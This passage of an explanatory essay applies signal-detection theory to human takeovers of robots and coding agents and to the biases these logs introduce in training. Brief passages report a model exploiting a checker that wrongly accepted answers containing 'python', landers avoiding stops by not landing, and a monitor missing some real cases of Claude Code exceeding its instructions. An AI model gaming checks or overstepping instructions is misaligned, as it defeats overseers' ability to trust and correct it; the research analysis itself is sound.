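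Some engineers want a robot to call for help whenever this controller would have stepped in. For that aim, the controller's boundary is the correct one. It is biased only relative to some other standard, such as the company's 20-second rule.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analysed labelling errors whose probability varies from case to case. If failing and sound windows with the same sensor reading are equally likely to be mislabelled, and that error rate is always below one half, a boundary set at a failure probability of one half remains correct. Any other boundary has to shift by an amount that depends on the error rate for each reading, so a single correction for the whole log no longer works.

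For ranking they need a different condition, roughly that errors are most common where the true state is most uncertain and become rarer on either side. In a test with handwritten digits, they flipped labels mostly near the boundary between sixes and sevens. Their preferred algorithm still classified 96 percent of new digits correctly when 30 percent of the labels were wrong, and 81 percent when 45 percent were wrong. But they flipped labels equally often on both sides of the true boundary, as would happen with a supervisor whose cut-off is exactly right, so the experiment tested noise without bias.

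The controller with the 26-second cut-off passes the weaker test because takeovers become more likely as stops get longer. The engineers can therefore still use the log to rank the windows correctly, and they only have to move the boundary.

### Errors shared with an alarm

An alarm can make even the ranking unreliable. In the example from the section on alarms, about 51 of the ideal supervisor's 67 needless takeovers follow a false alarm.

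Suppose fog on the lens causes the false alarms, and the danger classifier uses the same camera. The supervisor takes over in 54 percent of harmless windows with an alarm but 46 percent of failing windows without one. In the log, a harmless foggy window therefore looks more dangerous than a real failure that the alarm missed. More data would confirm this wrong order, and a robot trained on the log could learn to avoid fog but not the failures its alarm can't detect. Menon and colleagues (2016) note that ranking isn't safe in general when error rates have no particular relation to the true risk, and an alarm that misses certain kinds of failure can easily produce that situation.

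The supervisor in this example does everything right, but the alarm shifts the criterion in step with information available to the classifier. If the log records the alarm, engineers can treat windows with and without an alarm separately. The correct cut-off for equal costs, (H + F)/2, is then 76 percent after an alarm and 24 percent during silence, provided that errors within each group depend only on the true state. This correction fails if the supervisor simply obeys the alarm, because the log then duplicates the alarm's output and training on it adds no information that the alarm's designers lacked.

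### Which errors harm which use of the log

Takeover logs are used to train robots as well as danger classifiers. The robot-training methods described at the start treat a takeover as a demonstration or a penalty, or treat the absence of one as approval. These interpretations depend on H and F in different ways.

#### Copying the correction

Methods such as HG-DAgger copy what people do after taking over and ignore windows without a takeover. A missed failure therefore adds no false data, but it leaves a gap, and the gaps lie where the supervisor's sensitivity is worst. A needless takeover adds a demonstration in a situation the robot could handle. This is harmless if the human acts at least as well as the robot, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that to be far from certain. They also compared about 40,000 recorded human steps with what the fully trained robot would have done in the same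 situations, and the robot's choices were worth at least as much, so a robot that kept copying those corrections would eventually be copying behaviour no better than its own.

Benchmarks by Luo and colleagues show that this kind of learning can depend very little on well-timed takeovers. They compared HG-DAgger with their own penalty-based method, RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback). In some runs, the simulated expert took over in response to the robot's errors. In others, it took over at random, which amounts to a d' of zero. The scores below are averaged across good, middling and poor experts, on a scale where 100 is roughly the reference expert's level.

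| Simulated task | RLIF, takeovers follow errors | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger, takeovers follow errors | HG-DAgger, random takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 | 38 |
| Walking | 104 | 67 | 37 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 49 | 51 |

Randomly timed takeovers lowered RLIF's score on every task, while HG-DAgger's score fell on one task, rose on another and barely changed on the third. Results varied a lot between runs, and the random experts may have taken over more often and so supplied more demonstrations. RLIF also did better with random takeovers than one might expect from a meaningless penalty, probably because the expert's steps entered the training data without a penalty.

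#### Treating the takeover as a penalty

If errors depend only on the true state, the average penalty for a step is F when the robot behaves well and H when it behaves badly, which is equivalent to a penalty of F on every step plus H − F on bad ones. When all runs last equally long, the constant penalty doesn't change which behaviour scores best, so the criterion causes no bias. Raising c from 0 to 1.47 only weakens the signal, H − F, from 0.68 to 0.31. The danger classifier, by contrast, learned nothing useful at c = 1.47.

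In the main simulations by Luo and colleagues, the supervisor has an H of about 0.95 and an F of about 0.05. This gives a d' of 3.3 and a criterion of zero, so these runs show little about supervisors who are reluctant or too quick to take over. In a separate test, making the supervisor's judgement of the robot's actions less accurate lowered the trained robot's performance. RLIF has also worked with a real person, whose H and F nobody measured, supervising a robot arm. After six rounds of training, about 20 minutes in all, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole every time. In a second task, it unfolded a cloth 95 percent of the time after seven rounds.

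Errors near the cut-off are worse for this method than random errors. A controller who takes over whenever a robot has paused for 15 seconds will penalise pausing, even when the robot should wait for a gap in the crowd.

#### Treating silence as approval

Spencer and colleagues' method also learns from the stretches in which nobody intervened, so missed failures harm it most. At c = 1.47, 34 of the 50 failing windows go untouched, although they make up only 3.5 percent of all untouched windows. For the behaviour that causes those failures, the log therefore contains about twice as many approvals as objections.

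Late takeovers have a similar effect, because the method can treat everything the robot did before the supervisor acted as acceptable. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that the method then learns a cost function that is too optimistic. The paper compared several methods on simulated driving, and its own, which expects delays and asks people for extra labels, did best. Learning from people's preferences between pairs of drives came second, ahead of Spencer and colleagues' method and HG-DAgger. Very noisy extra labels reduced the new method's lead on the highway task but didn't eliminate it. A supervisor who demands more evidence also tends to act later, so a strict criterion harms this use of the log through both misses and delay.

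Many systems combine these uses. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one, Sirius, which treats takeovers both as corrections to copy and as evidence of how much people trust the robot, and weights the collected data accordingly. Errors in either interpretation can affect such a system.

### Emergency stops in a simulated lander

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, varied the supervisor's errors one at a time. Their main test was Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a program has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The supervisor was also a program, not a human. It had access to the best action and triggered an emergency stop when the lander's action fell short of it by more than a set margin. Its only control was this stop, which ended the attempt without showing what the lander should have done.

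They compared RLIF with a new method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning). Both penalise behaviour that leads to a stop. RIFT also penalises departures from a prior policy, the behaviour the lander had already learned by copying demonstrations. In simplified form, it maximises

−(chance of a stop) − ω × (distance from the prior policy)

summed over the steps of an attempt, with ω set to 0.001. Pronovost and colleagues treat RLIF as the case where ω is zero. The table gives the share of successful landings after training, tested without the supervisor.

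| Supervisor's error | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of needed stops | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of needed stops | 20% | 95% |
| Needless stop in about 80% of attempts | 47% | 92% |
| Needless stop in about 90% of attempts | 67% | 91% |
| Needless stop in about 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |
| Stops 16 steps late | 39% | 99% |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |

RLIF's results varied widely between runs, with margins of error of around 20 points, so its rises and falls under needless stops are weak evidence of an effect. But its performance clearly collapsed under long delays, because the penalty then fell on steps that had nothing to do with the mistake.

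Missed stops had almost no effect on RIFT's performance. If the supervisor presses the stop with probability H when it is needed, the average penalty falls from 1 to H. Dividing the penalty by 100 is equivalent to multiplying ω by 100, and Pronovost and colleagues found separately that RIFT performs nearly as well over a range of ω values spanning a factor of 10 to 100.

A needless stop adds a penalty and also ends the attempt, so the lander gets no experience of the later steps, including the landing. This is why the table gives misses per step but needless stops per attempt. If a successful attempt took 300 steps, an F of only about 1.5 percent per step would produce a needless stop in 99 percent of attempts. So an F of 1.5 percent harmed RIFT more than an H of 1 percent did.

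A reluctant supervisor may therefore produce better training data for logs of emergency stops. Suppose an attempt consists of ten windows in which nothing is wrong. The supervisor in the running example would needlessly stop 82 percent of such attempts at c = 0, but only about 7 percent at c = 1.47. The log would be cleaner, but the supervisor would miss 68 percent of real failures instead of 16 percent.

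Some of the damage from needless stops depends on how engineers record them. If the training program treats a stop as the natural end of the attempt, the lander loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards, a loss that can outweigh everything else. In a test with no penalty for stops, a lander trained this way still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues therefore have the program estimate the reward the rest of the attempt would have earned.

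One reason to doubt that RIFT would cope as well with a human who misses most failures is that the simulated supervisor's misses were independent from step to step. But a person who doesn't recognise a fault will miss it at every step. Even if the simulated supervisor missed 99 percent of needed stops, it would still have a 63 percent chance of stopping a lander that behaved badly for 100 steps.

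Much of RIFT's performance comes from the prior policy. RIFT barely improved on a prior that was trained only to avoid stops and that landed successfully nearly half the time. In that case, the log and the prior contained the same information, and neither specified that the lander should land.

Simple stopping rules more closely imitated a supervisor with blind spots. One rule stopped the lander only when it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid every stop by staying away from the ground, so it never completed the task, while RIFT learned to land. When the researchers tightened the rule so much that it would have stopped even the expert's normal approach, RIFT landed more slowly than in any example it had seen, and sometimes circled back for a second try. But with a rule based only on horizontal position, some of the landers trained with RIFT crashed into the ground,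 a failure that never triggered a stop under that rule.

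## Recovering sensitivity and criterion from takeover records

Engineers can correct a biased takeover log if they know the supervisor's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F), but they can't determine either rate from the log alone. Missed failures usually come to light, but a takeover prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was needed.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court only learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing if the judge releases the defendant. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a lender that had repayment records only for the loans its officers approved. D'Amour could check an AI system's judgment where it was stricter than the officers, but not where it was more lenient.

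According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), engineers can fill the gap using similar windows that the supervisor left alone if two conditions hold. Among windows with the same recorded data, the supervisor must be no more likely to take over in the failing ones than in the sound ones. The supervisor must also leave each kind of window alone at least some of the time. A supervisor who notices anything useful that the log doesn't record violates the first condition, and one who always takes over when a robot is lying on its side violates the second.

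### Different supervisors, identical logs

Even a log that records every missed failure gives only two numbers:

takeover rate = πH + (1 − π)F

missed-failure rate = π(1 − H)

H and F depend on d' and c, so the three unknowns are π, d' and c. In the running example, the supervisor takes over in 19.3 percent of windows and misses a failure in 0.8 percent. The table shows four situations that would produce this log.

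| Base rate (π) | d' | c | Needed takeovers per 1,000 windows | Needless takeovers per 1,000 windows | Takeover precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.16 | 0.32 | 12 | 181 | 6% |
| 5% | 2 | 0 | 42 | 151 | 22% |
| 10% | 2.63 | −0.10 | 92 | 101 | 48% |
| 15% | 3.17 | −0.03 | 142 | 51 | 74% |

The supervisor in the third row is more sensitive than the one in the second and works with automation that fails twice as often. Nearly half of the third-row supervisor's takeovers are needed, compared with about a fifth of the second-row supervisor's, but nobody could use their logs to tell them apart. If the supervisor does at least as well as chance, any base rate from about 1 to 20 percent fits the logs. More windows would make the estimates of the two observed rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

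The log can still show which of two working arrangements is better. The share of windows with a needless takeover equals the takeover rate plus the missed-failure rate, minus π. The average cost per window is therefore

C_M × missed-failure rate + C_N × (takeover rate + missed-failure rate − π)

If a company randomly assigns windows to two arrangements, π is the same in both and cancels out of the difference in loss. Suppose one group of controllers has the alarm from the earlier example and uses it ideally, while the other has no alarm. Per 1,000 windows, the alarm reduces takeovers from 193 to 113 and missed failures from 7.9 to 3.5. If a needless takeover counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 19, the alarm reduces the loss by about 168 units, which matches the full calculation. D'Amour credits the general result to Ben-Michael and colleagues. Ben-Michael and colleagues also show that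 the data can only set bounds on how a human-run system compares with an AI that has never acted by itself, because the outcome is unknown when the human stepped in and the AI would not have.

### Replaying takeovers

Engineers can estimate takeover precision by simulating what the automation would have done. Waymo, the self-driving car company, does this for disengagements, its term for when an operator switches off the automation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) analysed 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. For each disengagement, Waymo gave the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings, and simulated how the car would have driven over the next few seconds. If the simulated car crossed another road user's recorded path, Waymo used a model of human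 reactions to determine whether that person would have braked or swerved in time.

Fewer than one in 1,000 disengagements (29 in total) led to simulated contact. If contact is the standard for failure, only those 29 takeovers were needed. But this standard is narrow, and most of the operators' disengagements had nothing to do with safety.

Treating the 29 simulated contacts as hits and the 18 actual contacts as misses would also give a misleading H. Of the 18 actual contacts, 14 involved another vehicle hitting the Waymo car from behind, which an operator could hardly have prevented, and one of the 18 occurred with no operator on board.

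The method assumes the simulation is accurate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that predicting how people would have reacted to the car is critical. In the published analysis, each simulated person reacted in one fixed way, although a real driver might have been distracted. A few seconds of simulation is enough to assess a near-collision but not a stuck delivery robot, which might free itself a minute later.

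Engineers can replay a random sample of takeovers instead of all of them. In the running example, a sample of 200 would put precision between about 16 and 28 percent. Combined with the two rates from a large log, that range would put d' between about 1.8 and 2.2.

Software agents are easier to replay, because engineers can copy the agent's whole environment and let the copy run. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) did this by forcing each permitted intervention at a given point and scoring what followed. But over three repeated runs, the best choice changed at 345 of 725 points. A single replay is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular takeover was needed, but repeated replays would give a probability of failure.

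### Planting failures

A company can measure H by staging failures and recording the fraction its supervisors catch. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The company can then divide the missed-failure rate by 1 − H to get π, and use H, π and the takeover rate to calculate F.

This assumes that supervisors catch staged failures as often as real ones, and a small difference can cause large errors in the estimates. The supervisor in the running example catches 84 percent of real failures. If the staged ones are slightly easier and the supervisor catches 92 percent of them, the engineers will calculate a base rate of 10 percent instead of 5 and a precision of 48 percent instead of 22.

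Miss rates on staged failures can differ from those on real ones, as a test of an automated supervisor shows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a program that blocks dangerous actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The program missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The gap cannot all be attributed to the synthetic cases being easier, because the two sets involved different dangers and 52 cases leave a wide margin of error. Staged failures can also shift a human supervisor's criterion by making failures seem more common, as in the cell-labelling experiment by Epping and colleagues.

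### Ratings and rewards

Suppose supervisors also report, each time they leave a window alone, whether they had doubts. This adds one unknown, the level of evidence at which doubts begin, but it gives us two new numbers, how many windows they had doubts about and how many of those contained missed failures, so there are now four numbers for four unknowns.

Suppose the supervisor feels no doubt in 476 of every 1,000 windows. These windows would contain about 14 percent of the missed failures if π is 5 percent and d' is 2, but only about 7 percent if π is 10 percent and d' is 2.63. In 100,000 windows, that is about 110 missed failures in the first case and about 50 in the second. The calculation depends heavily on the tails of the normal distributions, where the normal model is least likely to be accurate.

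Using confidence ratings to estimate sensitivity and criterion also assumes that people's doubts reflect the evidence. Participants in the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were usually confident even when they had missed a defect, so their ratings would have added very little to the estimates.

Changing the rewards provides a second pair of missed-failure and takeover rates. Suppose a company pays more for leaving sound windows alone, and the missed-failure rate rises from 0.8 to 1.5 percent. Takeovers should then fall from 19.3 to 9.8 percent of windows if π is 5 percent, but only to 13.3 percent if π is 10 percent. The supervisor doesn't have to respond ideally, because the analyst estimates the size of the criterion shift. But the method assumes that π and d' stay the same. In the dot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, which varied rewards in this way, measured sensitivity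 fell when the criterion moved away from neutral.

### Comparing supervisors

The criterion also varies naturally from one supervisor to another. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, used such differences to study how radiologists diagnose pneumonia. Patients were assigned almost at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of cases.

If a company assigns robots to controllers at random, a controller who takes over more often than another and misses fewer failures may simply have a lower criterion, but one who takes over more often and also misses more failures must be less sensitive. Adding controllers doesn't let the analyst solve for exact values, because each one adds two numbers to the log and two unknowns, a d' and a c, which always leaves one more unknown than there are numbers. Assuming that everyone has the same sensitivity would fix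 this, but Gentzkow and colleagues reject that assumption for radiologists. They find that the data only partially identify skill and preferences, meaning the data narrow the possible values without determining them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers, and calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong.

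A company can learn more by having several people judge the same windows from recordings. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as an example. With three supervisors, each window produces one of eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns: π, three hit rates and three needless-takeover rates.

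The calculation starts with a guess about which windows were failing, such as the majority vote. The analyst uses this guess to estimate each supervisor's H and F, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each window was failing, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The result can differ from the majority vote. With three supervisors like the one in the running example, a window in which two would take over has a 22 percent chance of failing, compared with 89 percent if all three would take over.

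This method assumes that the supervisors' errors are independent given the true state of the window. If none of them can see a fault, they will all agree that the window is sound, and the analyst will conclude that they are highly accurate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a case in which nine leading AI models used as judges shared so many errors that they provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses agreement among experts to supplement missing outcomes, with calls to a child-maltreatment hotline as its real-world case. That paper's method did best in every simulation except under its known failure mode, but experts who share a bias can agree and still be wrong.

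### Correcting the training loss

Once engineers have estimated H and F, they can apply the loss correction of Natarajan and colleagues. For the supervisor with d' = 2 and c = 0, the corrected loss after a takeover is

1.23 × L_fail − 0.23 × L_sound

On average, the subtraction compensates for the needless takeovers. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends this method to any number of categories. Engineers arrange the error rates in a matrix and multiply the losses by its inverse. With two categories, the inverse doesn't exist when H equals F, since takeovers then contain no information about failure.

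The correction becomes unstable well before that point. With d' = 0.5 and c = 0, H − F is only 0.20, and the two multipliers grow to 3.03 and −2.03. Training then needs roughly 12 times as many windows as it does with d' = 2. Engineers can steady training by blending the matrix with one that represents a perfect supervisor before inverting it, but some of the bias remains.

If the criterion drifts, the estimates of H and F go out of date. Suppose engineers estimate them when c is 0 and correctly conclude that a danger classifier's boundary needs no adjustment. If the supervisor later becomes more reluctant to take over, a classifier trained on the new log will flag too few windows, and engineers relying on the old estimates will see no reason to correct it.

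Sensitivity can change too, especially when the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of automated checkers that score language models' answers during training. A checker that rejects an answer resembles a supervisor who takes over, and random errors weaken the training signal by the same factor, H − F. One checker rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. An engineer who applied the first figure to the stronger model would overestimate the share of wrong answers the checker catches by a factor of four.

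Models can tolerate a surprising amount of random error in a checker's verdicts. One model learned to solve 72 percent of a set of mathematics problems when the checker was wrong on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 76 percent when it was always right. Errors that a model can exploit are far worse. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python", and the model's true success rate ended at 0.6 percent instead of 85.6 percent. A correction based on average error rates can't prevent this, because the model changes how often the error occurs.

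### What the Claude Code figures can show

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files, but users can let it approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users turned on full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by a user's 750th session. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn lasts from the user's instruction until Claude Code stops working.

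Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that change explained the whole rise, and sessions with and without auto-approval had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 21 percent of turns with auto-approval and 1 percent without it, rates that Anthropic could check directly.

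Refusing a permission request is also a takeover, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, which means they refuse about 7 percent. If the interruption figures leave out these refusals, users may not be stopping the agent more often overall.

Other changes can also explain a rise in interruptions, even if the approval setting has no effect. The next table treats each turn as a window and starts with a hypothetical new user who has d' = 1.75, considers both errors equally bad, and works with an agent that would fail in 10 percent of turns. This user interrupts 5 percent of turns, and each change in the table raises that rate to 9 percent.

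| Change with experience | d' | c | π | Interruptions that were needed | Missed failures per 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (new user) | 1.75 | 1.26 | 10% | 70% | 65 |
| Detects trouble better and adjusts c to match | 3.05 | 0.72 | 10% | 88% | 21 |
| Wants less evidence | 1.75 | 0.84 | 10% | 57% | 49 |
| Sees the agent fail more often | 1.75 | 1.26 | 22% | 86% | 142 |
| Detects trouble much less well, with c unchanged | 0.22 | 1.26 | 10% | 14% | 87 |

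Experienced users could therefore miss a third as many failures as new users, or more than twice as many. The last row is implausible for people who use the tool every day, but we can't rule it out from the interruption rate alone.

A change in the mix of tasks could also raise the interruption rate, even if people handle each kind of task as before. Suppose users interrupt 3 percent of turns on routine work and 15 percent on difficult work. If difficult work grows from a sixth of all turns to half, the overall rate rises from 5 to 9 percent.

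The mix of tasks changed during this period. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent between October 2025 and April 2026, and the estimated value of the average session rose by 27 percent. Everyone in the analysis of experience had signed up after September 19, 2025, so experienced users' sessions tended to be later. People who reached 750 sessions within five months were very heavy users and may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

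The evidence that sensitivity improves is indirect. Anthropic found verified success in 15 percent of sessions with users rated as novices, and in 28 to 33 percent of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. But those ratings measured knowledge of the task, not experience with Claude Code. In their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found no clear benefit from experience with AI agents.

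Some interruptions aren't responses to failure. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Of these, 32 percent supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 19 percent came from users who had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Experienced users may interrupt more often just because they know sooner when they have what they need.

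#### Data that would separate the explanations

The missed-failure rate differs in every row of the table, but it is hard to measure in software because a defect may stay hidden for months. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns and objected to the result after another 45.7 percent. Many of these objections were to failures that the user hadn't interrupted. But the median turn lasted only about 20 seconds, so waiting for the agent to finish was often easier than stopping it.

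Objections also miss defects that nobody noticed. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65 percent of what it produced, compared with 56 percent where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that problems between developers and agents became less frequent over time. But it counted a problem only when the developer objected, so less attentive developers would also have produced a decline.

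Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by following the same users from their first sessions and comparing interruption rates within each approval setting and type of task. Separating d', c and π would also require outcome data. With users' permission, researchers could estimate takeover precision by copying projects at a random sample of interruptions, letting the agent continue several times in each copy, and having reviewers judge the results. Reviewing a random sample of uninterrupted turns would give an estimate of the missed-failure rate that includes defects users never found.

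The reviewers would need to know what each user wanted. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65 percent of respondents reported intervening because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they requested. An agent can make either mistake and still produce code that passes every test, so a reviewer who saw only the code would count many of these interruptions as unnecessary.
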